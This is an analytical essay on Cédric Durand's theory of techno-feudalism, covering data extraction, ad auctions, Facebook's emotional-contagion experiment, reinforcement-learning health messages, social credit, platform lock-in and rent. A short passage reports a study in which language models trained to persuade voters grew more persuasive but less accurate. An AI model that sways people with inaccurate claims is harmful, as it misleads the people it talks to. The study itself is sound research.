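# Cédric Durand on algorithms, data extraction and AI as instruments of techno-feudal power

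## Durand's 2020 book and the competition for data

In *Techno-féodalisme*, Cédric Durand (2020) proposed that large digital firms increasingly profit from dependence and predation, as feudal lords did, rather than from production. These firms use data and algorithms to do so. Durand has since extended the argument to generative AI.

Durand, born in 1975, is a French economist in the Marxist tradition who teaches at the University of Geneva. He wrote his doctorate on Russian metallurgy after the Soviet Union. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) names his best-known books as *Fictitious Capital* (2014), on the dynamics behind the financial crisis, and his book on techno-feudalism, which Verso published in English as *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism* (2024). INDEP's *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (2026) announced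 in October that Polity had published a further book, *Beyond Techno-Feudalism*.

Durand took the word "techno-feudalism" from *Cyberpunk*, a role-playing manual by the hacker Loyd Blankenship. On 1 March 1990, US Secret Service agents searched the offices of its publisher, Steve Jackson Games, in Austin, Texas, and seized computers, printers and the manuscript. They were investigating Blankenship because the Bell telephone company had noticed a copied file about the 911 emergency system on his server. The case came to nothing, but the raid brought the book publicity. In the section on economics, Blankenship imagines companies that offer their workers protection in return for loyalty, an attitude "sometimes called techno-feudalism" (quoted in Durand, 2024, *From Cyberpunk Dystopia to the Techno-Feudalism of Today*). He adds that without regulation, corporations form quasi-monopolies and buy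 up or eliminate their rivals.

Durand uses the passage as a hint. He cites some real trends alongside it, such as the fall in multinationals' effective tax rate from over 35% in the 1990s to under 25% in the later 2010s, but says outright that none of this proves anything.

Durand makes his main argument in four chapters. The first is about what he calls the Silicon Valley consensus, the belief among policymakers since about 2000 that start-ups and innovation would renew capitalism. He challenges it with five paradoxes, including that the start-ups grew into monopolies and that innovation did not bring the expected growth. The second chapter, on digital domination, covers the competition for data, the steering of behaviour and China's social credit system. The third covers intangible assets (software, databases, trademarks) and the power they give multinationals over their supply chains,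 well outside the technology sector. Durand waits until the fourth chapter to ask what feudalism was and whether the digital economy has come to resemble it.

### Rent, predation and feudalism

Rent is income from controlling access to something scarce, as opposed to income from producing something. A landowner who charges a farmer for a field collects rent even if he never improves the soil. Durand uses a Marxist version of this idea, in which workers across the economy create a pool of surplus value, the value beyond what they receive in wages, and firms compete for it. Some firms add to the pool, while a rentier firm draws on it but stays removed from production. *Digital Serfs*, Darcillon's (2023) review of the book, lists the kinds of rent Durand finds in the digital economy: rent from patents, natural monopoly, intangible assets that a firm can extend at almost no cost, and control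 of the information systems on which innovation depends.

Predation is gaining by taking value that others have created. Durand takes a stricter definition from the economist Mehrdad Vahabi, who describes it as allocation by appropriation, backed by violence, in which the predator has more power than the victim from the start. This definition includes a mafia boss, who may well protect the people he robs, but excludes a pickpocket, who has no standing power over his victim. Predation is at best a zero-sum game for the economy as a whole, and it is negative-sum when the taking uses up or destroys resources.

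Economic historians have disagreed about whether serfdom fits this description. Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1971 that it was essentially a contract in which the serf gave labour in exchange for the lord's protection and justice. Durand sides with their critics. The castle had little room, the lord chose whom to admit, and the farms and villages lay outside the walls. A peasant who fled had to carry tools and food to uncleared land, and would probably end up under another lord. For Durand, an arrangement that one side can hardly leave and the other can change at will is extortion. The dispute is relevant to digital services because people who hand over their data also get something useful in return.

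Durand relies on a formula for feudalism as a whole by Guy Bois, a historian of late medieval Normandy. *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022) gives it in English as "the hegemony of small individual production" plus a "seigneurial levy" that rests on political or other extra-economic force. Peasants farmed separately, with their own tools, on land that the lord let them use. The lord demanded labour or payments from them, and this was a separate act from the farming. A capitalist, by contrast, organises the work himself, and his profit arises in the same hours as the wage. Competition also forces him to invest in better methods. Lords and peasants felt little of that pressure, and productivity under feudalism stayed low.

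Durand thinks that only the levy has returned. In his 2022 article, a reply to the critic Evgeny Morozov, he says explicitly that small individual production has not. People depend more than ever on the work of others for food, heat and communication, a development that Marxists call socialisation. But he argues that what the big technology firms earn from their position is closer to a road toll or to Bois's levy than to payment in a market exchange. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), Durand makes the same distinction and dismisses as absurd the question of whether digital technology is taking us back to the Middle Ages.

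Bois's levy rests on coercion and Vahabi's predation on violence, but Google does not use force against its users. Durand replaces force with dependence, arguing that platforms are like fiefs because users would lose too much by leaving. This stretches both definitions considerably, and he grants that the likeness to medieval Europe is "distant and incomplete".

### Why original data are scarce

A firm must control something to collect the levy, and in chapter two Durand looks for it in data extraction. Things people do anyway, such as driving, shopping or paying a bill, leave a record when they involve a device or an online service, and whoever controls the device or service can keep that record. Durand's list of sources includes till receipts, bank transactions, thermostats, travel passes, industrial sensors and DNA samples. The firm pools records from many sources, searches them for regularities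 with algorithms, and uses the results to improve a service or sell advertising. A better service attracts more people, who leave more records.

Durand argues that the number of good places to collect data is limited, much as the number of oil wells is. A firm must be present where someone's journey takes place to record it, even though it can then copy the record a million times. Many writers treat data as abundant because this copying costs almost nothing apart from the electricity. Durand compares digital services with older means of production on scarcity and on how returns change as a firm expands.

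| Means of production | Scarcity | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Absolute | Decreasing |
| Industry | Relative | Increasing |
| Digital | Absolute | Increasing without limit |

Oil, like land, has decreasing returns. Durand puts the cost of extraction at about $4 a barrel in Saudi Arabia and $40 in the newer oil sands of Alberta, so latecomers pay more. In car manufacturing, by contrast, a new factory usually produces more cheaply than the old ones. Newcomers to the digital economy face the same problem as latecomers in oil, because the best sources of data are taken and the remaining ones cost more for what they yield. An established firm faces the same prices, but each new source also makes the data it already holds more useful, which can outweigh the extra cost.

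Durand's example is the voice assistant Siri. It came out of a research programme with US military funding, a start-up ran it briefly in 2010, and Apple bought it within months. Durand explains the purchase by arguing that the software was worth more alongside Apple's other data and services than on its own. He accepts that firms may also buy start-ups to get rid of future competitors, but does not think this motive fully explains such purchases.

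Durand assumes in the book that original data are scarce, and he offers no measurement of this scarcity. The comparison with land is also flawed, because a phone's manufacturer, its network operator and several apps can all record the same journey, while two lords cannot harvest the same field. The scarce resource is probably a position from which a firm can see a great many journeys and connect them with purchases and searches. That weaker claim is enough to support most of what follows.

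Durand draws on the convergence thesis of Nick Srnicek, a theorist of platform capitalism, which holds that if good positions are limited, firms from unrelated industries will eventually want the same ones. Srnicek argues that platforms expand towards sources of data, wherever those are. He contrasts this with ordinary mergers, in which a company buys a direct rival to gain market power, or a supplier or distributor to link stages of production. He lists Facebook, Google, Alibaba, Uber and General Electric among the companies that have become direct competitors in this way. *The challenges of platform capitalism*, published by the British think tank IPPR, makes the same argument. It notes that Google began in search, Facebook in social networking and Amazon in shopping, and that connected household devices are one of the areas where they compete.

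Durand also gives the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers. Citing an analysis by the bank UBS, Durand argues that Alphabet stands to gain most from the time people spend in the car, when it can offer them maps, search and video and collect data from these services. He also quotes Amazon's annual report, which lists retailers, publishers, search engines, social networks, logistics firms and electronics makers among the company's competitors. The list is weaker evidence than it seems, since companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about every conceivable rival.

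### Android, clicks and health apps

Android, Google's operating system for phones, is Durand's clearest case of a firm securing such a position. Google gave the software to phone makers for free, which let it get around Apple's closed software ecosystem and become the default way onto the internet from a phone. By Durand's figures, 88% of smartphones ran on Android in 2018, and Google's own apps were among the most used. Google made its money from advertising instead. He reports that advertising brought in 87% of Alphabet's revenue in 2017, and that the company held a third of the world market for online advertising, $74 billion out of $224 billion.

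Durand begins his account of why advertisers would pay so much for data in the 1990s, when hardly anyone made money on the web. American firms spent about $550 million on web advertising in 1997 and $2 billion in 1998, compared with about $285 billion on advertising of all kinds. Websites, like newspapers, charged by the size of the audience, so advertisers paid for every page view. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble objected, and from 1996 it insisted on paying the web portal Yahoo only when someone clicked on the advertisement.

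If nobody clicks on an advertisement, the advertiser loses money under payment by view, while under payment by click the website has given its space away for nothing. In the 2000s search engines settled on a combination of the two methods, based on the predicted click rate, an estimate of how many clicks an advertisement will get per view. They auction the space using this rate and measures of the advertisement's quality. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 a click for an advertisement that is predicted to get 1 click in 100 views, and another offers $1 for one that is predicted to get 3. The first advertisement is worth 2 cents per view and the second 3 cents, so the second advertiser wins with the lower bid.

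Under this system a better prediction is worth money, and a firm that knows more about the person looking at the page can generally predict better. As early as 1999, the marketing scholars Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak wrote that firms would have to identify visitors and collect data about them across many sites to measure properly how people respond to advertising. They also expected a conflict with privacy. Durand concludes that a commercial web requires exhaustive surveillance, which he connects with what Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. "Requires" is perhaps too strong, because somebody who types "running shoes" into a search engine has already revealed most of what a shoe shop needs to know, and the engine can estimate clicks from the query alone. Personal histories matter more on a social network, where people are usually not looking for anything.

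Facebook, the largest such network, gathered part of its data through software development kits, ready-made code that other companies build into their apps. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Durand names three apps that passed information to Facebook without telling their users: Breethe, for meditation; Instant Heart Rate, which measures the pulse; and Flo, which tracks periods and ovulation. The kits sent data on how often and how long people used an app, their location and their device. They could also send what users had typed in, which in Flo's case meant the dates of their cycle.

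In exchange for the data, developers got an analysis of their customers that no medium-sized company could have produced alone, based on what Facebook advertised as a community of 2 billion people. The users, whose bodies the data described, had no part in this exchange. Facebook matched the incoming records with its existing profiles and used them for market research, for choosing what to show each user and for targeting advertisements. Advertisers paid more per click to reach, say, people who exercise or who want a new sports car.

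The rules on this kind of tracking have tightened since the book appeared. In January 2021 Flo settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused it of sharing health data after promising to keep them private, and agreed to ask for consent in future. In August 2025 a California jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken the state's privacy law by collecting data from Flo's users. Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has barred the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services unless the user agrees.

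Since April 2021 Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before they track people across other firms' apps and websites. Durand's book came out too early to discuss this, but the episode fits his argument about positions well. Apple could impose the rule on Facebook because it controls the operating system on which Facebook's app must run.

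## How algorithms predict and steer behaviour in the 2020 book

In his second chapter, Durand moves from how firms obtain data to what they do with them. He argues that no collection of data, however large, gives an objective picture of society without theory. Someone has to decide what to record, and an algorithm that looks for regularities contains assumptions about which ones matter.

Durand also argues that data reproduce existing inequalities. In one of his examples, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that software can compare them, placed European-American names near pleasant words and African-American names near unpleasant ones. In another, software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars learned mostly from pictures of light-skinned people and misses dark-skinned pedestrians more often, which puts them at greater risk of being hit. Engineers can reduce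 such errors, for instance by adding pictures, but Durand thinks the worry would remain because a system that predicts everyone equally well still gives its owner a means of influencing them.

### Algorithmic governmentality and surveillance capitalism

Durand takes the term "algorithmic governmentality" from the Belgian philosophers Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*. "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for the ways authorities shape conduct, including without direct orders. Rouvroy and Berns begin with the automatic collection of data. People mostly leave traces rather than hand over information, and since nobody yet knows what the traces will be used for, consent means little. Software then searches the data for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. It compares each person with a changing set of correlations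 instead of with an average, as older statistics did. In the definition Durand quotes, the purpose is to model and anticipate possible behaviour and "affect it in advance".

Durand is most concerned about this last step because it bypasses people's own judgement. People can argue with a law because its demands are explicit, but a well-timed prompt can set off an action before they have formed a wish. Durand fears that people and communities will lose the ability to defy algorithmic predictions. He does not consider this inevitable, but he expects the risk to grow as firms use these methods for profit.

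Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business model behind this. Firms turn human experience into data, use the data to predict behaviour, and then try to change that behaviour to make the predictions more certain. Shops paid to have Pokémon Go players sent to them, for example, and a lender can remotely disable the car of a customer who has fallen behind on payments. Durand sees this as a reversal of twentieth-century economics. John Maynard Keynes built his theory on uncertainty about the future, and Friedrich Hayek built his on knowledge that no central authority could gather, while these firms compete to make people predictable. A line in the book about "piloting" behaviour sums up Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, though Darcillon quotes it as if it were Durand's verdict on capitalism in general.

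Durand takes his objections to Zuboff from *Capitalism's new clothes*, Morozov's (2019) review of her work. Morozov thinks her focus on what is new about surveillance makes the rest of capitalism look normal. He also argues that her ideal is the sovereign consumer, who needs protection as an isolated individual. Durand adds the economic questions he finds missing, such as what changed in production to make the surveillance business possible, and why competition rewards it.

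This second criticism is only partly fair. Zuboff (2019) describes surveillance capital as "pitted against the entirety of our societies" and names democratic sovereignty among the things it threatens. But Durand also disagrees with her about what the data are. Following the philosopher Frédéric Lordon, he argues that a large group produces something that exceeds its members and then acts back on them, as a language or an institution does. One person's search history is of little use, but the patterns in millions of histories hold a collective power, which the firm captures and returns to individuals as guidance. The guidance gives them new abilities, but they lose some autonomy because the firm decides how it reaches them. Stronger individual privacy rights would not give the group control over what it has produced.

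### Amazon's recommendations

Amazon's recommendation software starts from products rather than from customers with similar tastes. It works out which items tend to appeal to the same people and stores a list of related items for each one. When a customer buys or rates something, the software looks up the related items and combines them into suggestions. It does most of the calculation in advance, so the suggestions appear quickly. It also takes account of sequence and time, for example by suggesting the second volume of a series after the first, or products for a child who is getting older.

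Durand describes the relation between recommendation and action as circular, because a prediction helps produce the evidence that confirms it. When a customer buys a suggested item, her purchase strengthens the recorded link between that item and her earlier purchases, which makes the software more likely to suggest it to the next customer.

Durand reports that recommendations generate about 30% of page views on Amazon and lead to 80% of the videos watched on Netflix. These figures measure how often people follow a suggestion, not how often it changes what they do. Someone who has finished the first volume of a trilogy may click on a recommendation for the second when she was about to search for it anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts estimated that at least three quarters of the clicks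 on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened without them.

### Experiments on users

Firms can run randomised experiments to measure the effect of a recommendation or a design. They show one version of a page to a random group of users and another to the rest, then compare what the groups do. Durand traces the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who chose at random which plots of oats would get fertiliser and set out his approach in 1926. Ron Kohavi and Roger Longbotham, two Microsoft researchers whom Durand quotes, wrote that large sites such as Amazon, Facebook and Google each run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year. Microsoft has tested changes as small as font size on its search engine, Bing, and such changes can be worth millions of dollars. Firms must choose their measure of success carefully, because a design that attracts more clicks may also drive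 visitors away.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, called such experiments the standard for establishing causality. Durand replies that Varian is technically wrong, since a test can show that a new colour goes with more clicks but cannot explain why. Durand is right that the experiment leaves the mechanism unexplained, but it does identify a cause. If a firm merely observed that people who saw a red advertisement clicked more often, the reason might be that it had shown the red version to keener shoppers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the colour. The correction helps Durand's larger argument, because a firm that wants to steer people needs to know what its changes will cause.

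The experiment Durand discusses at greatest length is reported in Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 English-language users. It withheld posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted from a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

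| Posts held back | Change in positive words | Change in negative words | Words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points | +0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | 99.7% |

The points are percentage points of all the words a person wrote. The largest emotional effect, 0.1 points, is one fewer positive word per thousand. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so this amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The effect is 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny. Word counts are also a rough guide to feelings.

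Small shifts add up across a whole network. If 100 million people each write 200 words a week, they produce 20 billion words, and a shift of 0.1 percentage points removes 20 million positive words, or nearly 3 million a day. Kramer and his co-authors made a similar argument with an even smaller effect, 0.001 of a standard deviation, which they estimated would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Such totals matter to an advertiser or in a close election, but they do not show that Facebook controlled anyone's mood, because the influence on each person was still slight.

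Durand concludes from the last column that Facebook has a commercial interest in showing people more emotional posts, because they wrote less when they saw fewer. People wrote 3.3% less when positive posts disappeared, which is a much larger effect than the change in tone and more relevant to a company that earns money from activity on its site.

None of the participants had specifically agreed to take part. The researchers relied on Facebook's general data policy, which users accept when they open an account. After public criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on human research. But he was concerned that it may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Durand considers this case unusual mainly because the results became public.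 Firms generally keep their experiments secret because the findings can give them an advantage over competitors.

### Machines that test messages on people

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved partly by playing against itself. Durand worries about applications in which the software tries out actions on people. His example is a program that sent exercise messages to patients with type 2 diabetes.

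Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) give the full results in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*. They used phones to record the walks of 27 inactive patients over 26 weeks. Seven patients received the same reminder every week. For the other twenty, a program chose each morning among a reminder to do more, praise for the patient's own progress, praise for doing better than others, and no message. It followed a partly random rule for the first three months. After that, it used the patient's age, sex, recent activity and earlier messages to predict which option would most increase walking by the next day. It still sometimes sent less promising messages to keep learning.

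Walking increased over time under the learned messages (a daily trend of +0.012) and declined slightly in the control group (−0.004). The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper gives the unit as minutes in one place and as a share of the patient's target in another. If the unit is minutes, the gain would be about one extra minute a day after three months. A measure of long-term blood sugar fell by an average of 0.28 percentage points across all patients, and by more in the personalised group once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. But the control group was very small, at seven people, and received fewer messages than the others. Doctors were also free to change anyone's medication or diet.

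In a later trial with a fairer comparison, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group received daily messages chosen by an algorithm, another received daily messages chosen at random, and a control group received only a weekly mood question.

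| Group | Estimated daily steps at the start | Increase | Estimated daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by algorithm | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The group with selected messages improved much faster, but it also started lowest and finished only slightly ahead. The difference at the start could be due to chance, so part of the gain may be a return to these people's usual level. Still, this trial gives better evidence than the first that an algorithm can learn which messages work.

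Durand considers steering to be domination when firms organise the capture and return of collective data for their own ends, unrelated to those the affected communities might choose. By this standard the first diabetes trial was not domination, because the patients were steered towards their own health, gave written consent and set their targets with a doctor. Yet Durand presents the trial as an example of machines that impose arrangements on people to get the behaviour a sponsor wants.

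Durand could have made a better case against the trial by pointing out that some of its messages were untrue. The program told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group, although there were no groups. That message led to the largest increase in walking the next day. A doctor can share a patient's goal and still mislead her about the means, so his test of whose ends are served is not enough. It also matters whether people can find out how someone is influencing them, and whether they can refuse without losing much. Facebook's experiment fails both of these tests, even though its effect on any one person was tiny.

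### Feeds and chatbots since 2025

Domination in this sense can exist even when the influence is weak. But Durand also follows Zuboff in saying that these systems deeply affect behaviour and reduce autonomy, which would require a strong influence. Recent experiments have found larger effects than Facebook's, though nothing close to control.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to political opponents or to democracy up or down the X feeds of 1,256 consenting Americans. After ten days, people's feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023.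 People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on some current issues, but not in their party loyalty. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. A feed can therefore have lasting effects by changing whom people follow, and a short experiment may miss these effects.

Chatbots can change opinions more than this in a single conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructing the models to persuade made them considerably more effective, mostly because they made more factual claims. The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, which is a difficulty for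 Durand's account, in which the power to steer people comes from detailed knowledge of them. However, the participants had agreed to talk about politics, and the study measured only their stated opinions, so it doesn't show how much chatbots change behaviour.

### Reputation scores and social credit

Durand ends the chapter with systems that score people. He introduces them through a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad, so they offer low prices, and owners of good cars withdraw from the market. Online trade in the 1990s had the same problem, since buyers could not inspect the goods or check who was selling them. The auction site eBay solved it by having buyers and sellers rate each other, which gave both a reason to behave well. Airbnb and Uber adopted similar ratings.

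Users can interpret an average of other people's ratings themselves. Platforms have since added signals that users cannot see, such as the wording of private messages between Airbnb hosts and guests, and have begun to judge the options for users by ranking them. Durand points out that platforms can abuse this ranking, as when Amazon places its own products above those of other sellers. Facebook has scored users' reliability from 0 to 1 to limit false news, without disclosing the criteria. It could hardly publish them, because people would then adjust their behaviour to get a better score.

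Durand's example of scoring across a whole society is China's social credit system, which the government presented as a way to restore trust in a country where fraud and food-safety scandals were common. The system also aimed to make bank loans easier to get. Local authorities experimented widely. In Rongcheng, residents lost points for littering and gained them for visiting an elderly person. Durand writes that in 2018 the authorities blacklisted 3.59 million companies and prevented 17.46 million people from buying plane tickets and 5.47 million from buying high-speed train tickets. The Associated Press, which covered the same official report in 2019, reported the travel figures as blocked purchases. A debtor who tried five times would be counted five times, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

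Durand is more careful about the system than many Western commentators were at the time. He says it has nothing to do with the single score in the television series *Black Mirror*, and he knows of no sign that the central government uses models to predict behaviour. Two thirds of the databases on its main platform concerned companies, and only a fifth concerned individuals. He also cites a survey by Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin in which 80% of respondents approved of such systems, though people may hesitate to criticise the government under an authoritarian regime.

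Later research supports this caution and goes further. Vincent Brussee's *Social Credit* (2023) describes China's social credit system as a fragmented set of records and blacklists that officials use mainly to enforce existing rules, especially on businesses. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities that they needed a legal basis for the penalties they imposed, and Rongcheng later made its points scheme voluntary. Durand also gives prominence to Sesame, a private programme run by Alibaba's financial arm, which scored 520 million people partly on what they bought and whom they sent money to. The central bank never gave Sesame its own credit bureau licence, and it worked largely as a loyalty scheme.

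The Chinese system is therefore a poor example of algorithmic governmentality. Someone who ignores a court order to pay a debt and then cannot buy a plane ticket knows which rule he broke and how to get off the list. In 2018 the authorities removed from the list 3.51 million people and organisations that had paid what they owed. This is ordinary deterrence with better record-keeping, and it can be harsh. The hidden scores of Facebook or the dating app Tinder, which ranks possible partners by secret criteria, are closer to what Rouvroy and Berns meant by the term.

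## Dependence on platforms and the dispute over rent, 2020 to 2023

A firm cannot profit much from steering people who can easily leave. Durand argues in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) that people stay because the services firms build from users' pooled data have become hard to do without.

Users also find it hard to reclaim what they have produced together. Durand explains this with Lordon's book *Imperium* (2015), which is about states and other institutions. Members of a small group can see what they have made and change it. Among millions of people, doing so becomes work for specialists, and whoever employs them can use the group's power for other purposes. With data, the specialists are data scientists who work for the firms.

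### Google Maps and the feedback loop

Google Maps depends on data from the phones of people who use Google's software. Google can't infer much from one phone moving slowly along a main road, because its owner may be on a bicycle. If two hundred phones slow down at the same spot, there is probably a traffic jam. The software estimates the speed on each possible route and suggests the best one. Drivers who follow the suggestion change the traffic, and Google uses new data from their phones to update its advice to the next drivers. Google can also find a user's destination in their email or calendar and offer a route before they ask.

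Navigation services give each driver knowledge that no driver could gather alone. Durand also associates these services with a loss of autonomy, which is harder to see for drivers, since most want the quickest route anyway. The loss is clearer for a restaurant owner, whose business may depend on whether Google shows the restaurant on its map.

In 2005 Google opened its maps to outside developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's data. Developers could add their own information to the map, and Google received data on how people used these additions. Durand contrasts this arrangement with the early web, where anyone could publish a page and link to any other on equal terms. On a platform, the owner controls the core and outside developers supply the extras. Users can choose among the extras, but the platform's owner keeps the users' history.

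### Lock-in and the digital glebe

Durand uses Microsoft Word mainly because his publishers, colleagues and students do. By his figures, Microsoft's Office programs had 1.2 billion users and brought in $26 billion in 2016. Good free alternatives exist, but someone who switches alone risks garbled documents, and nobody can get everyone to switch at once. Economists call this lock-in. It is stronger for services that also hold a person's contacts, search history and passwords. Firms have a reason to strengthen it by making their services work badly with competitors' services.

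Durand's "digital glebe" is the platform equivalent of the lord's land, which serfs were not free to leave. He compares what users lose by quitting platforms with the risks serfs ran by fleeing. Consumers can live without the big digital services if they accept some social isolation. For businesses and platform workers, Durand calls the constraint absolute. This is too strong, and he admits almost immediately that they can sometimes change platforms at a high cost.

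Lock-in can also end. In his 2022 reply to Morozov, Durand himself recalls that MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it. Because lock-in results partly from companies' design choices, the law can weaken it. The Digital Markets Act now requires the largest platforms in the European Union to let users take their data elsewhere, whereas a serf could not take his field with him. The Act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask for this.

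*Coordonner pour dominer*, a review of the book in Contretemps, contrasts platforms, which mostly rule over users, with lords, who ruled over peasants who worked for them. The reviewer finds it hard to see how ruling over users divides people into classes, which a Marxist theory ought to explain.

### Uber and economic dependence

Uber's drivers are a better test of the comparison because they do work for a living through a platform. The company had 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018 and insisted that they were independent contractors. Treating them as employees would have raised its driver costs in the United States by an estimated 20% to 30%.

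Uber defends the arrangement by arguing that it gives drivers autonomy. Drivers use their own cars, choose their hours and can switch to another app whenever they like. Surveys suggest that they value this autonomy. In a study that Durand cites, four economists, one of whom worked for Uber, valued the flexibility at 40% of drivers' earnings.

Durand accepts that flexibility matters to drivers, but points out how closely Uber controls their work. It follows each trip in real time, sets fares by rules that drivers cannot see, forbids drivers to take passengers' contact details and can deactivate their accounts. When a California law threatened to make drivers employees in 2020, Uber loosened some of these controls there, letting them see the destination and estimated fare in advance and refuse a trip without penalty. That November, after the book came out, California's voters exempted app-based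 drivers from the law.

These concessions reduced subordination, the legal term for taking orders from an employer. Durand argues that economic dependence would remain even if Uber gave no orders. A driver working alone cannot offer passengers instant matching, a record of ratings or prices that adjust to demand. Uber can profit from drivers' work because they cannot provide the same service without the platform. Similarly, French law already requires businesses that profit from the work of artists and authors to contribute to their social insurance without being their employers.

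The distinction is useful because a court that looks only for orders will miss this kind of power. The evidence on flexibility does not refute the distinction, since people can value an arrangement and still depend on it. The 40% figure also does not show that drivers are better off as contractors. Employment law does not forbid flexible hours, although a company that had to pay a minimum wage for every hour would probably limit how many drivers could log on.

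The freedom to switch platforms is a more serious problem for Durand. Someone who has both Uber and its competitor Lyft on their phone depends on having an app, but not on Uber in particular. If the two companies compete for drivers and passengers, neither can take a large cut for long. Durand describes Uber's finances as fragile, and the company did not make an annual operating profit until 2023. Economic dependence therefore produces a rent only if the platform also has few rivals.

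### Four kinds of rent

In chapter three, Durand moves from individuals to companies and asks how some companies take so much of the value that whole supply chains produce. Drawing on his work with the economist William Milberg, he adds three kinds of rent to the familiar rent from intellectual property.

| Rent | Source of the income | One of Durand's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | A legal right to exclude others from an invention, a work or a brand | Drug patents |
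| Natural monopoly | Control of a network that one firm can run more cheaply than several | Apple's management of its suppliers |
| Differential rent of intangibles | Costs that hardly rise with output, while suppliers' costs do | Nespresso compared with coffee growers |
| Dynamic innovation rent | Privileged access to data from a whole supply chain | Walmart's information system |

Durand sees supply chains as having the same features that make a railway a textbook natural monopoly. A railway becomes more useful the further it extends, much of its cost is fixed, and its owner cannot recover the money spent on laying track. Apple gave up its own factories but kept control of nearly every stage from design to retail, and suppliers that have adapted to its system depend on it.

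A hypothetical example shows how the differential rent works. Suppose a shoe brand spends $10 million on design and software, and pays a contractor $10 to make each pair, which sells for $25. If it sells 1 million pairs, design costs $10 a pair and the brand makes $5 million. If it sells 10 million, design costs only $1 a pair and the brand makes $140 million. Its sales have grown tenfold and its profit 28-fold, while the contractor still gets $10 a pair. Besides the difference in costs, this result requires a contractor too weak to demand a higher price and rival brands unable to undercut the $25. Without some other barrier, such as a trademark, competition would pass much of the gain on to shoppers.

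Dynamic innovation rent is closest to Durand's argument about platforms. The firm that organises a supply chain also runs its information system, so it collects the data. Engineers can use these data to find weaknesses and test improvements, which makes data an input to research and development. Siemens, for example, collects readings from sensors in the turbines, scanners and other machines it sells, and analyses them on its own cloud platform. Manufacturers and their customers bargain hard over who owns such data.

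Walmart recorded about a million transactions an hour from 245 million customers, and combined them with data from more than 17,500 suppliers. Each supplier could see how its own products were selling, while Walmart could see the data for all of them. It could use this wider view to improve its logistics and its choice of products, which would bring in more business and more data, so this kind of advantage can renew itself, unlike a patent, which expires.

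Durand calls the result intellectual monopoly, a few firms' lasting control over knowledge, data and the means of producing more of both. The term comes from the economist Ugo Pagano, who applied it mainly to patents and copyright. Durand thinks that workers, rather than information, still produce value, and that control of information has become the most powerful way to capture it.

Large retailers had some of this power over their suppliers long before they could analyse suppliers' data. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay on Durand's book and two others, notes that French farmers were protesting against the buying power of supermarkets in the 1960s. The essay makes this point against the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who has his own techno-feudal theory, but it also applies to Walmart.

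### Critics and replies

Durand concludes his book by suggesting that firms may now invest more in "forces of predation" than in production. Lebayle and Pinsard (2021), in *L'économie numérique*, were among the first to challenge him at length. According to Durand's summary, they argued that analysis of the digital sector should start from the logic of capitalism, particularly its imperialist dynamic. Much of his third chapter would fit that approach, since it describes companies in rich countries profiting from factories in poor ones.

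In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, published in *New Left Review* in 2022, Morozov asks why firms that supposedly live on rent spend so much. Alphabet's research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020, including the cost of running its computer infrastructure, and employed more than a million people. Including infrastructure hardly weakens Morozov's case, because a firm that passively collected rent would not pay for that either.

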